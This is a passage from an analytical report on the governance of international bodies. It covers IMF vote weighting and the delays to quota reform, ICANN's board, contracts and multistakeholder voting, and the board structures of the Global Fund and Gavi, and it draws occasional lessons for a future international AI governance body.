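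Power matches weight best at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58% the United States has 16.9% of the power, close to its 16.5% of the votes. The largest relative gap for any country is then under 3%, and it belongs to Japan. The thresholds that the IMF actually uses give quite different results:

| Member | Share of votes | Share of power at 50% | Share of power at 85% |
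|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 23.3% | 2.9% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| China | 6.1% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| India | 2.6% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| Nigeria | 0.52% | 0.48% | 0.83% |
| Nauru | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.05% |

At 50%, the United States has more power than its votes suggest, and the other large members have less. At 85%, it appears to have no more power than Japan, although it is the only member with a veto. This is because the index treats every combination of members as equally likely. Combinations that reach 85% usually do so narrowly, so losing Japan would defeat them almost as surely as losing the United States. But the United States can block a decision alone, while Japan can block one only if enough other members also oppose it. The index does not capture this difference well, so its figures for 85% are a poor guide to who can stop a quota reform.

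The assumption also matters at lower thresholds, because allies tend to vote together. Aleskerov and colleagues, whose work Petróczy reviews, included countries' likely partners in their measure of power. They found that under an 85% rule, the constituency led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States.

Raising the ordinary threshold to 58% would make decisions harder, which is the same trade-off between decision costs and exploitation costs. About half of all possible combinations of voters can win under a simple majority, but only 26% can at 58% and 23% at 59%. Petróczy's calculation also takes the vote shares as given, so a threshold that matches power to vote share would not help a country whose share is out of date.

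A change in voting weights can reduce a country's share of the votes while increasing its voting power. In 1980, Dreyer and Schotter found that a proposed amendment to the IMF's treaty would have this effect on 38 countries. Negotiators who compare only vote shares can therefore misjudge who gains from a reform.

### The 2010 reform

The treaty requires the governors to review quotas at least every five years. Putting a reform into effect can take as long as that.

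In October 2010, finance ministers from the G20 group of large economies agreed to double quotas and shift votes towards fast-growing emerging economies. The deal also gave them more seats on the Executive Board, according to the IMF's *G20 Agreement on Quotas and Governance*. The governors approved the package that December. It raised total quotas from SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion, protected the shares of the poorest members, and put Brazil, China, India and Russia among the ten members with the largest quotas.

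Many governments still needed their legislatures to agree after the governors approved the package. The US administration supported it, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015. The amendment that reformed the Executive Board took effect on 26 January 2016, more than five years after the G20 agreement.

The United States held up the reform without voting against it. When a measure needs 85% of the votes, a country with 16.5% can block it, even if its own government supports the measure, because its legislature fails to act. A founding treaty can specify who votes in the international body, but each member's constitution determines whose approval that member needs before it can vote.

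### The 2023 quota increase

The next increase did not redistribute votes. At the IMF's annual meetings in Morocco in October 2023, members failed to agree on an American-backed plan to raise quotas without giving larger shares to China and other emerging economies, according to Arab News' *IMF closes Morocco meetings without consensus on funding terms, conflict language* (2023). They promised a "meaningful increase" in resources by the end of the year. They also agreed to add the third seat for sub-Saharan Africa, according to Trends MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat*.

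In December the governors completed this review, the sixteenth, by approving a 50% increase in every member's quota. This leaves vote shares essentially unchanged, which made the deal easier to accept for members who would have lost votes in a redistribution. The increase takes effect when members with 85% of total quotas have consented.

Three years later the increase still has not taken effect. (Petróczy's study treats it as in force since late 2024, but uses the correct current votes.) In April 2026 Lawder reported for Reuters that a US spending bill passed in March had left out the increase, although the administration included it in its next budget request. Also in April, the ministers who set the IMF's direction said they looked forward to completing approvals "with no further delay" (Aljadaan, *Chair's Statement Fifty-Third Meeting of the IMFC*). In October the US Treasury Secretary,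 Scott Bessent, was still working to secure congressional approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026).

### Realignment in late 2026

The seventeenth review could change the shares themselves. Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, expected the review in 2028 and called it the first chance since 2010 to change the shares significantly. They warned that members would see the outcome as illegitimate if countries such as India and China did not receive larger shares. They reported that the United States and Japan were reluctant to increase China's role substantially.

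So far members have agreed on principles. In April 2025 they decided to proceed in stages, and a year later the IMF (2026) published the Diriyah Guiding Principles. Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the poorest members, without "excessive change" in any member's share in a single review. Members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets its own standards, but they have agreed to work on a new one.

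The American conditions make an early realignment unlikely. In *Statement by Mr. Bessent* (2026), the Treasury Secretary accepts that shares should reflect countries' economic positions, but insists that any realignment rest on a new formula. He also wants future reviews to depend on whether the IMF needs more money, and said in October that it has enough. If both conditions hold, members must first agree on a formula that reduces some members' votes, and then show that the IMF needs more money, though its largest shareholder says it does not.

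Emerging economies continue to press for change. In September 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the BRICS countries called for a stronger voice in the IMF and World Bank, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). The BRICS countries have enough votes to block a quota deal they dislike but far too few to pass one of their own.

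IMF members disagree about more than quotas. The Bretton Woods Project (2026) counts the April 2026 ministerial meeting as the eighth to end without a joint communiqué, and attributes this to rivalry between major shareholders. The chair issued a statement instead, though members had agreed on most of its text.

### Fast loans

The IMF can act much faster when it lends. The Executive Board approved about $21 billion for South Korea on 4 December 1997, thirteen days after the country announced that it would seek a loan. It approved $1.4 billion in emergency finance for Ukraine on 9 March 2022, thirteen days after Russia's full-scale invasion began.

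The IMF's Executive Board, which is based in Washington and meets continuously, can approve a loan by a simple majority. The staff prepare the terms, and the money comes from resources that members have already committed, so legislatures don't have to approve each loan. The same members decide on quota increases, but an increase needs 85% of the total voting power and, in many countries, legislation.

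How quickly the IMF acts also depends on what it is deciding. A crisis loan gives the borrower money and protects its creditors, whereas a realignment of votes gives some members a larger share only by reducing the share of others. Forethought quotes Stephen Zamora's 1980 observation that the most efficient agencies were the least democratic, yet also operated with the most consensus. Zamora credited their narrow functions, objective criteria and competent staff as well as their voting rules. The IMF's record fits this explanation, because weighted voting has not made it quicker to reform the votes themselves.

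This suggests that an AI body should give urgent decisions to a standing board with powers and money agreed in advance, and that its founding treaty should include a timetable for updating the voting weights, so that a member with a veto cannot preserve an old distribution by doing nothing.

### Do shareholders' allies get better terms?

Developing countries have long complained that the IMF attaches harsh conditions to loans and treats allies of its creditor countries better. A simple comparison of allies with other borrowers cannot show whether the alliance explains any difference in treatment, since allies may also have different economies or stronger policies.

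Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland looked for a better test in temporary membership of the UN Security Council. Countries hold these seats for two years, often by regional rotation, so a seat can make a government politically valuable without changing its economy. Using data from 1951 to 2004, they found in *Global Horse Trading* (2009) that temporary members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, after accounting for economic and political conditions. They did not find that their loans were larger.

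Their later study, *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015), examined up to 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. Loans to Security Council members carried about 30% fewer conditions. They concluded that the IMF's major shareholders softened the terms to gain influence over the Council.

Dreher and Nathan Jensen found a similar pattern in *Independent Actor or Agent?* (2007), which covered 206 letters of intent from 38 countries between 1997 and 2003. A letter of intent sets out the policies a borrower promises to follow. Governments that voted more like the United States at the UN received fewer conditions, especially before elections. This is weaker evidence than the Security Council studies, because a government's UN votes may change along with its economic policies.

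A count of conditions is also an imperfect measure of how strict a loan is, because one demand to close failing banks can be harder on a country than five reporting requirements. Still, the studies reach similar results using different measures of political importance. They are better evidence of capture than anything in the ILO's record, since a country's usefulness to large shareholders is not part of the IMF's stated purpose for lending.

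They do not show that vote weights cause the favouritism. The directors rarely vote, and the IMF generally does not publish individual directors' positions in board discussions. Large shareholders could also influence the staff before a proposal reaches the board, or influence the choice of managing director. Every managing director so far has been European, although no rule requires this. Equal votes might reduce such influence but not end it.

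### The creditors' reply

Defenders of weighted voting usually argue that creditors will not fund a body whose lending they cannot influence. If borrowers could outvote lenders, they say, borrowers could approve their own loans on easy terms, and the lenders would stop contributing.

The US position in 2026 shows why other members take US influence seriously. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants strict conditions on loans and less work on climate, gender and social issues. In October he warned that the IMF must speak out on distortive trade and currency policies "or risk being sidelined". The National (2026) reports that Bessent saw the IMF and World Bank moving closer to the US position. The US also influences the IMF's agenda and budget, where the 85% rule mostly does not apply.

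But members sometimes provide money without receiving votes for it. Besides their quotas, they lend to the IMF through bilateral arrangements, which do not add to their votes. At the time of the 2023 talks, about $185 billion of these arrangements were due to expire. Lenders can refuse to renew them, which may be a good substitute for voting power, and many of the lenders already had large quotas. So contributions need not match votes exactly, but these loans are not evidence that large creditors would accept having little say.

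The reply also supports giving more votes to countries willing to pay more. In 2023 the United States backed a quota increase that would raise money from China without raising China's share. If votes should follow contributions, it is hard to justify keeping a rising contributor's share fixed to protect the shares of older contributors.

China has meanwhile helped to create an alternative, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016. It weights votes by contributions and has about 100 members, not including the United States. Forethought notes that the United Kingdom joined with around 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with around 1%. Evidently, countries will join a weighted body even with little voting power when they want what it offers. At the IMF, China objects more to the size of its own share than to weighted voting.

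## ICANN: shared control by firms, technical groups, users and governments

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit founded in 1998, coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. Governments have no vote on its board and mostly give advice, whereas they hold half the votes at the ILO and all of them at the IMF. Internet companies, technical groups and users draft ICANN's policies and choose almost all its directors, either directly or through a committee.

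### Authority through contracts

Every web address ends in a top-level domain, such as .com, .org or .uk. An organisation called a registry runs each top-level domain, and registrars sell names in it to the public. Computers find each domain through the root, a master list of all top-level domains and the servers that hold their records. ICANN decides which domains enter the root and on what terms. It also coordinates the allocation of the numerical addresses that devices use.

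ICANN has no legal power to regulate anyone. Under its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022), it holds no "governmentally authorized regulatory authority" and may not regulate what websites publish. Firms obey it because they have signed contracts. A registry for a generic domain such as .org needs an agreement with ICANN, and a registrar needs accreditation. These contracts commit firms to certain policies that ICANN adopts later, including ones they opposed. A firm that refuses can lose its contract, and a domain outside the root works for almost no internet users.

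Managers of country domains such as .uk have accepted much less control by ICANN. They can choose whether to join ICANN's country-code group, and membership binds them only to policies made through that group's own procedure.

The contracts also protect firms. Nobody can use ICANN's review procedures to argue that registry contracts in force on 1 October 2016, or their renewals, exceed ICANN's mission. Verisign's contract to run .com lets it raise the wholesale price by 7% in some years. It did so every year from 2021 to 2024, bringing the price to $10.26 per name, according to webhosting.today's *ICANN is opening the door to new domain extensions* (2026). Together, the four increases raised the price by about 31%.

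An AI body could govern by contract in the same way if it controlled something developers could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips. Otherwise, developers could decline to sign.

### How directors reach the board

The board has sixteen voting directors.

| Who nominates them | Directors |
|---|---|
| Nominating Committee | 8 |
| Regional bodies that allocate internet addresses | 2 |
| Managers of country domains | 2 |
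| Registries and registrars of generic domains | 1 |
| Other businesses and non-commercial groups | 1 |
| Individual users | 1 |
| None (ICANN's president has a seat automatically) | 1 |

The Nominating Committee matters most because it fills half the board's voting seats. Under the 2022 bylaws it has fifteen voting delegates. Six come from business groups, including registries, registrars and internet service providers, and five come from the committee that represents individual users. Civil society has one delegate. The other three come from the country-domain managers, the address bodies and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards. Business groups therefore form the largest bloc but need support from other delegates to control the committee.

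National officials cannot be directors, but governments send a liaison who can speak but not vote. When the Nominating Committee fills a seat, it must ensure the board has at least one director from each of five world regions and no more than five from any one, not counting the president. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* notes that directors must act in what they believe to be ICANN's best interests and do not represent the groups that nominated them. An IMF director, by contrast, casts the votes of particular countries.

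### Two houses for generic domains

The Generic Names Supporting Organization develops policies for generic domains. Working groups draft them, and then the organisation's council votes in two houses. The house for firms under contract with ICANN has seven votes: three for registries, three for registrars and one for a Nominating Committee appointee. The other house has thirteen: six for other commercial interests, six for non-commercial groups and one for another appointee.

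An ordinary policy needs a majority in both houses. A council supermajority gives a policy more force, and contracts can require one before a policy imposes new obligations on firms. The council can reach a supermajority in three ways.

| Type of approval | Votes needed from contracted house (of 7) | Votes needed from other house (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority | 4 | 7 |
| Supermajority, two-thirds of each house | 5 | 9 |
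| Supermajority, three-quarters of the contracted house | 6 | 7 |
| Supermajority, three-quarters of the other house | 4 | 10 |

A policy needs at least four of the seven votes in the contracted house. Registries and registrars hold six of them, so together they can block any policy without outside help, which employers at the ILO cannot do. Non-commercial groups have no such veto. If all six of their members opposed a policy, the six commercial members and the appointed member could still approve it in their house by seven votes to six. If six members of the contracted house also voted for it, the policy would have a supermajority. The commercial members could be outvoted in the same way.

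Getting a subject onto the agenda is easier. More than two-thirds of either house can start work on a policy within ICANN's remit, so nine members of the non-contracted house could force the firms to discuss a rule but not to accept it. ICANN can also negotiate obligations directly into its contracts without a council vote.

The board makes the final decision, but the council's vote limits its discretion. If a council supermajority supports a policy, the board must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the board (eleven directors) find that it is not in the interests of ICANN or its community. Without a council supermajority, a simple majority of the board can reject the policy.

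### Government advice and the Empowered Community

Any national government can join the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board must consider the committee's advice and explain why if it doesn't follow it. If the governments reach consensus, the board can reject their advice only with 60% of its votes, or ten of its sixteen directors, so the governments need to persuade only seven directors to prevent a rejection. But if a single government objects, the 60% requirement no longer applies.

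Since October 2016 the directors have also answered to the Empowered Community. Its five members are the Governmental Advisory Committee, the users' committee, the address bodies, the country-domain managers and the generic-names organisation. Together they can remove a director, recall the entire board, and reject budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes. The board needs their approval to change the most important bylaws or sell most of ICANN's assets. They can go to court to enforce these rights.

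Most of the Empowered Community's powers are powers to block decisions. It cannot propose a bylaw amendment. It formally appoints fifteen of the directors, but it must appoint whomever the nominating groups choose. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member* describes this appointment power as strong but narrow, and notes that individual participants have neither equal votes nor a general right to direct the corporation.

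The procedure can work quickly when nobody objects. On 3 May 2026 the board adopted changes to two articles of the bylaws. The changes needed the Empowered Community's approval, which Empowered Community Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026) confirmed two months later.

### The worldwide election of 2000

ICANN's early bylaws called for internet users to elect just under half of its directors, according to the *Interim Report* (2001) of NAIS, a study by academics and non-governmental organisations. In 2000 ICANN held an online election for five of its 19 board seats, one for each world region.

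More people tried to register than ICANN had prepared for. Over 158,000 had registered by the end of July, and InternetNews' *ICANN Swamped With At-Large Registrations* reported that many others could not get through. Of the registrants, just over 76,000 activated their memberships. Voting closed on 10 October, and ICANN (2000) announced that over 34,000 people had voted, about 45% of activated members and 22% of registrants.

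Some winners needed very few votes. In North America, Karl Auerbach, a Cisco engineer and fierce critic of ICANN, received 1,075 votes to Barbara Simons's 771 and Lawrence Lessig's 725, according to ClickZ's *The Election Is Over* (2000). A company or campaign that organised a few hundred more voters could have changed who represented the continent's users.

HPCwire (2000) reported low turnout and disputes over the campaign. The Carter Center, which monitored the election, found in its *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections* that the design created satisfactory conditions for an acceptable election and that the technology protected the casting and counting of votes well. But it also found that the system depended heavily on good faith, and that available technology made it hard to provide all the safeguards the Center wanted. The report called the election experimental.

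ICANN did not repeat the experiment. It had planned to review the users' programme in 2001, and NAIS (2001) described a major debate that year over the future of broad participation. A reform in 2002 ended the elected seats. The new bylaws, which ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* dates to December 2002, let the Nominating Committee fill eight of the board's fifteen voting seats and gave users an advisory committee. Users later regained one board seat, which their committee fills without a worldwide vote.

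Users elected five ICANN directors in 2000, but the board could end their right to vote by rewriting the bylaws, and those five directors were a minority of the board. The Empowered Community could now block such a change, but it did not exist until 2016.

The election's problems would be harder to solve for an AI body, since more people would have a reason to manipulate the result. A worldwide electorate also does little for affected populations if only a few thousand people in each region vote.

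### The end of US stewardship in 2016

For its first eighteen years ICANN worked under agreements with the US government, which had to authorise changes to the root. Many governments resented this, and some wanted to move ICANN's functions to the United Nations.

In March 2014 the US Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement. It ruled out any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. That November, six of ICANN's groups, including the Governmental Advisory Committee, set up a working group to make the board more accountable. The working group finished its main proposals in February 2016, and they became the basis for the Empowered Community.

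Some members of Congress opposed the handover, arguing that authoritarian governments might gain control. Four US states sued to stop it, but a federal judge refused to intervene. The government's contract expired at the end of September 2016, and the new bylaws took effect on 1 October, about two and a half years after the announcement.

*Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (Jongen and Scholte, 2021) quotes the lead American official calling legitimacy "perhaps the most critical component" in extending this type of governance. The US government could shape the result without a vote because no plan could succeed without its consent. It gave up direct control but prevented rival governments from taking its place. Firms, technical groups and users gained new formal rights. ICANN also remained a California corporation under American law, which mattered four years later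 when an investor tried to buy the .org registry.

### The dispute over .amazon

In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to run .amazon. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its people. Neither country could vote on the application, so they sought consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee. The United States initially blocked consensus but withdrew its opposition in July 2013. The committee then advised ICANN to reject the application, and the board did so in May 2014.

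Amazon then used its right to an independent review. In July 2017 a review panel found that the board had relied on the governments' advice without giving adequate reasons of its own, and recommended that the board reconsider the application. Amazon negotiated with the countries of the Amazon basin, which wanted shared control of the domain, but they did not reach an agreement. In May 2019 the board accepted Amazon's proposal, under which the company would set aside some names for those countries. The domain entered the root in 2020, eight years after the application.

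The company prevailed because it had a right of review, while the governments had only a right to advise. Their advice still delayed the domain for years. Because the committee works by consensus, one government could block its advice, and the committee could give this advice only after the United States stopped objecting.

### The attempted sale of .org

In November 2019 the Internet Society, a nonprofit, asked ICANN to approve the transfer of its Public Interest Registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. The registry ran .org, a domain that many charities use. The domain had 10.5 million names, according to iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital*.

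The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, so the decision belonged to ICANN's board. Charities with .org names had no vote. ICANN asked the registry for more information three times, in December, February and April. The registry responded with draft commitments to protect the public interest. ICANN later reported that the board also considered more than 30 letters from interested parties and comments from a public forum.

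In April 2020 California's Attorney General, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse consent to the .org buyout. He had no seat in any of ICANN's groups, but his office supervises nonprofits in California. The board refused consent on 30 April. Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, quotes the board's conclusion that "the public interest is better served in withholding consent". Murphy also reports that Ethos called the decision a dangerous precedent for the industry. The board left the registry free to apply again if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion from a nonprofit.

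The opponents of the sale won, but it is hard to tell whose opposition decided the outcome. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that the board may have weighed the risk of fighting Ethos in court against the risk of fighting Becerra. If so, one state official had more influence than the world's governments normally have through their committee. His influence came from ICANN's location, so where an AI body has its headquarters could matter as much as who votes in it.

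### Fourteen years between application rounds

The board decided on the .org sale in less than six months, but making a general policy takes longer. ICANN accepted applications for new generic domains in 2012 and did not do so again until 30 April 2026. A working group began revising the rules for the next round in early 2016. The generic-names council approved its recommendations in February 2021, and the board adopted most of them in March 2023. Staff and participants then needed another three years to write the detailed rules and prepare for applications.

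The new round closed on 12 August 2026 with more than 1,600 applications, according to CADE's *ICANN receives more than 1,600 applications in 2026 new gTLD round* (2026). Murphy's *New gTLDs* (2026), written before ICANN had a final count, reported roughly 300 fewer applications than in 2012.

Applicants must pay $227,000, which excludes most community groups. ICANN reduces the fee for some of them to between $34,000 and $57,000. webhosting.today reports that 75 organisations from 27 countries applied for the reduced fee, compared with three in 2012. ICANN expected to be able to help about 40.

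The long gap did little obvious harm to people who already had domain names, but it kept new competitors out of the market. Existing registries therefore had less reason to hurry than companies that wanted to enter.

### Who takes part and how they see ICANN

Jongen and Scholte carried out the most detailed surveys of ICANN's legitimacy. Between October 2018 and July 2019 they interviewed 467 participants: all 30 people who had served on the board since 2015, 132 staff members and 305 others from ICANN's various groups. They also interviewed 62 informed outsiders, who worked on internet governance but did not take part in ICANN. They asked interviewees to rate their confidence in several institutions from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

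| Institution | ICANN participants | Informed outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF, which sets technical standards | 3.14 | 2.80 |
| Regional address bodies | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum, a UN discussion forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Respondent's national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Confidence in ICANN was highest among its staff (3.11) and board (3.00), and lower among other participants (2.45). Confidence hardly varied between sectors. Registries and registrars averaged 2.45 and civil society 2.39. Jongen and Scholte had expected business to be more confident because it holds much power in ICANN and benefits from the organization. Government participants averaged 2.58, even though they have less formal power than the firms.

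A companion survey covered 860 political and social leaders in six countries and in international organisations. Half of them gave no opinion of ICANN. The rest gave it an average of 1.7 out of 3, which placed it fifth among fourteen global institutions and well ahead of the IMF. Jongen and Scholte did not survey the general public because so few people know what ICANN is. Its legitimacy therefore rests mainly on acceptance by a small group of specialists.

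Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, asked the same 467 participants who had more influence. Respondents saw the largest inequalities by language and geography. On a scale where 3 is the greatest inequality, they rated the advantage of fluent English speakers at 2.21 on average and that of people from richer countries at 2.18. The averages for race, age and gender were between 1.1 and 1.4.

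About a quarter of the 467 respondents were white men over 40 with advanced English from richer countries, while only five were younger women of colour with limited English from poorer countries. The researchers chose people who had attended at least three of nine recent meetings, so they missed anyone who could not afford to attend or had given up in frustration.

Most participants who noticed these inequalities considered them a problem, but except for geography, these concerns were almost unrelated to their confidence in ICANN. They cared more about things like accountability and whether ICANN solved problems. Jongen and Scholte concluded that insiders are unlikely to insist on greater equality. A body can therefore seem legitimate to its regular participants even when many of the people it affects do not take part.

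### The cost of taking part

ICANN's working groups are open, but effective participation takes time, travel and knowledge. The 2022 bylaws do not require ICANN to pay travel costs for people who work on generic-domain policy, though it may choose to. BTW Media's *ICANN's articles without members* observes that some organisations spend years learning the vocabulary and procedures.

Critics argue that this favours people whose employers pay them to attend. For example, .org has 10.5 million names, so a price increase of one dollar a year could earn the registry as much as $10.5 million, enough to pay many full-time representatives. A charity with one name would lose a dollar, so it has little reason to send anyone to a meeting. Giving commercial and non-commercial groups equal numbers of council seats does not remove this advantage, because paid participants can also do more of the drafting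 before a vote.

Capture could plausibly happen this way, but the evidence that it has is incomplete. The surveys measured perceived influence rather than which groups won policy disputes. Contracted firms have a veto and Verisign has obtained valuable pricing rights, yet the board stopped a billion-dollar sale that a registry's owner wanted. The strongest evidence of an imbalance is the voting rules, which let the firms that a policy would bind block it.

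Defenders of ICANN's model reply that control by governments would be slower and less free. ICANN's own record gives little support to the claim about speed, since it took seven years to agree on rules for another round of domains, while the ILO took about three to adopt its convention on platform work. But ICANN's policies can bind firms through existing contracts, without the wait for national ratification.

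The argument about freedom is more convincing. ICANN is not allowed to regulate online content, and its directors cannot be government officials. A body controlled by states might use the root to punish websites or countries that its members disliked. ICANN participants' low confidence in the ITU fits this concern, but they are hardly neutral judges of a rival institution. Also, 28% of respondents did not know enough about the ITU to rate it.

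Denying governments control of ICANN also does not make its meetings cheaper to attend. Since 2012 ICANN has spent heavily to bring in people from under-represented regions. Jongen and Scholte suggest that this may explain why participants from Africa, Asia and Latin America had slightly more confidence in ICANN than those from Europe and North America. Among leaders outside ICANN, whom it had not tried to involve, confidence was 1.27 out of 3 in the Philippines and 1.29 in South Africa, compared with 1.93 in the United States.

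## The Global Fund and Gavi: board seats for donors, industry and affected communities

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, created in 2002, pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, has paid for vaccines in such countries since 2000. Both are Swiss foundations. On both boards, governments vote alongside charities, companies and private foundations. The Global Fund also reserves a vote for people living with the diseases it fights.

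### Two groups of ten at the Global Fund

Under the bylaws of the Global Fund (2022), the board has twenty voting members with one vote each and eight nonvoting members, including the chair, the executive director and the World Health Organization (WHO). The voting members form two groups.

| Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|
| 8 public donors | 7 developing countries |
| 1 private company representative | 1 charity from a developing country |
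| 1 private foundation representative | 1 charity from a developed country |
| | 1 person living with HIV or from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria |

Developing countries have seven seats, one for each of the WHO's six regions and a second for Africa. The Global Fund's *Constituencies* page shows that the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan each have their own donor seat. Other donors, such as Canada, Switzerland and Australia, share seats.

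Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, any voting member can call a vote, and a motion then needs the support of two-thirds of the members present in each group. When all ten members of each group attend, a motion needs seven votes in each, so four members of either group can block it even if the other sixteen voting members support it. If only eight members of a group attend, three of them can block a motion. Because the threshold is a share of the members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

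This is chambered voting, which makes motions harder to pass but prevents donors and implementers from outvoting each other. If each member again has an independent 70% chance of favouring a motion, it would get the required fourteen votes from a single pool of twenty 61% of the time, but would pass both groups only 42% of the time. No single member has a veto. The United States has 5% of the votes and needs three allies in its group to block a decision, whereas at the IMF it can block a quota increase alone.

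The rule protects developing countries better than it protects patients. The implementer group needs seven of its ten votes to approve a decision, and its seven government members can supply them all even if the community member and the two charities object. The community vote therefore matters most when developing-country governments disagree with each other. That is awkward for groups such as drug users and sex workers, whom many governments treat as criminals.

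The board can also act without a meeting by circulating a motion, which passes unless four members of one group object. A motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object, so ten implementers objecting together could not overturn the refusal without four objections from the donor group. In an emergency between meetings, the chair and vice-chair, who come from different voting groups, can decide for the board. If they disagree, the chair decides.

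### Twenty-seven votes at Gavi

Gavi's board is larger than the Global Fund's and has no separate groups. Gavi (2026) lists 18 seats for representatives, nine for independent individuals and one for its chief executive, who has no vote. The statutes reproduced in Gavi's *Review of Statutes and By-Laws* (2017) divide the representatives' seats as follows.

| Who holds the seats | Votes |
|---|---|
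| Independent individuals | 9 |
| Developing-country governments | 5 |
| Donor governments | 5 |
| WHO, UNICEF and the World Bank | 3 |
| Vaccine makers (one from industrialised countries, one from developing countries) | 2 |
| Gates Foundation | 1 |
| Civil society | 1 |
| Research and technical health institutes | 1 |

Like the Global Fund, Gavi tries to reach consensus first. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, which is 18 if all 27 vote. The 2017 statutes set this threshold, although Forethought lists Gavi among bodies that decide by majority. In June 2020, Gavi revised its statutes and replaced its by-laws with new operating procedures. The summary in Gavi's *Revision of Statutes and Introduction of Operating Procedures* (2020) highlights changes to how the board appoints members and organises itself, but mentions no change to the voting threshold.

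Blocking a decision at Gavi takes ten of the board's 27 votes. A decision can still pass by 22 votes to 5 if all five developing-country governments oppose it, or if all five donor governments do. The nine independents are one vote short of blocking. Civil society has one vote, so it needs nine allies to block a decision, while the three community and charity members at the Global Fund need only one ally.

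Gavi's *Board and Board Committee Operating Procedures* (2020) require every voting member's written approval for most decisions taken by email. A member who doesn't reply therefore stops the decision, whereas at the Global Fund that member has in effect agreed. In exceptional circumstances, Gavi's chair can call a meeting at two business days' notice instead of seeking a decision by email.

### How community representatives get their seats

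Governments nominate the workers' delegates at the ILO, but they do not nominate civil society's board members at either health fund. Each Global Fund constituency chooses its own board member, normally for two years, subject to any minimum standards the board sets.

Gavi's rules are more detailed. Its Governance Committee must nominate the person a constituency picks, unless that person lacks the minimum qualifications or the constituency broke its own selection procedure. A constituency can appeal to the full board, and it can replace its member at any time. The board can remove a member by a three-quarters vote of the other members, but the constituency then chooses the successor.

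These rules keep outsiders from interfering with civil society's choice, but they do less to ensure that the choice reflects what patients want, since neither fund requires a ballot of patients or parents. A single community member at the Global Fund also has to represent people with three diseases across the world, and may know much more about one disease than the others.

Money affects how well a representative can do the job. Under its statutes, Gavi does not pay board members but may cover their reasonable expenses. The Global Fund's bylaws do not guarantee constituencies any money for staff or for consulting the people they represent. A donor ministry has officials to read long board papers, but a patients' network may have almost none. At the Global Fund's board meeting in July 2026, members discussed how to make governance more efficient. Many warned that smaller delegations, or more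 work outside formal meetings, could harm constituencies with fewer resources, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026).

That document is an example of accountability. Ten days after the meeting, the delegation published it for civil society and community groups that had not attended. It describes what the board discussed and what the delegation argued on each subject, so readers can object if they think their representatives took the wrong position. But it gives no vote counts for the board's two substantive decisions, and readers cannot compare how members argued with how they voted.

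Global Fund board members represent their constituencies. The bylaws also require them to act in the Fund's best interests, but that duty is subject to their role as representatives. A member who represents affected communities and believes a cut will harm patients but save the Fund can therefore put the patients first.

### Vaccine makers on the board that buys vaccines

Vaccine makers have two votes on the board of Gavi, which buys their products. This is a clear conflict of interest, because higher prices benefit the makers and leave Gavi with less money to vaccinate children. The usual remedy is recusal, in which a member with a stake in a decision takes no part in it. Gavi's procedures require a conflict-of-interest policy for its governing bodies and a process for members to declare conflicts.

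Declarations depend on members recognising and admitting a conflict. In June 2012 Gavi's board went further by giving the smaller Executive Committee authority to approve commercially sensitive decisions. Manufacturers had held a seat on the committee since 2008, but in 2012 they chose not to seek reappointment. A Gavi statement in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *GAVI “strengthens governance structure”* (2012) quotes the board's chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, as welcoming the "voluntary move". Gavi's *Amendments to Statutes and By-Laws* (2012) list the committee's seats, and none belongs to a manufacturer.

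Gavi later closed the Executive Committee and set up a Market-Sensitive Decisions Committee. By 2020 this was the only standing committee that could make decisions for the board; the others only advised it. In 2025 it met informally to help finish work on the risks in Gavi's new market-shaping strategy, according to minutes from Gavi (2025).

Manufacturers still influence decisions that affect their sales. The full board must approve Gavi's long-term strategy and any major new programme, and a decision to support a new vaccine can be worth more to its maker than a slightly higher price. DCVMN, the network of manufacturers in developing countries, can also send a representative of one of its companies to the committee that advises on programmes and policy (DCVMN, 2021). In June 2026 Gavi's Governance Committee recommended filling the network's board seat until June 2029 (Gavi, 2026).

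The best-known pricing dispute concerned the pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against pneumonia and meningitis. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, campaigned for Pfizer and GSK to cut the price to $5 per child. The companies replied that they already charged Gavi much less than rich countries paid. For years they were the only suppliers, which would have given them bargaining power even without a board seat. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that industry votes raised prices, but it shows why a buyer should exclude sellers from its discussions of what to pay.

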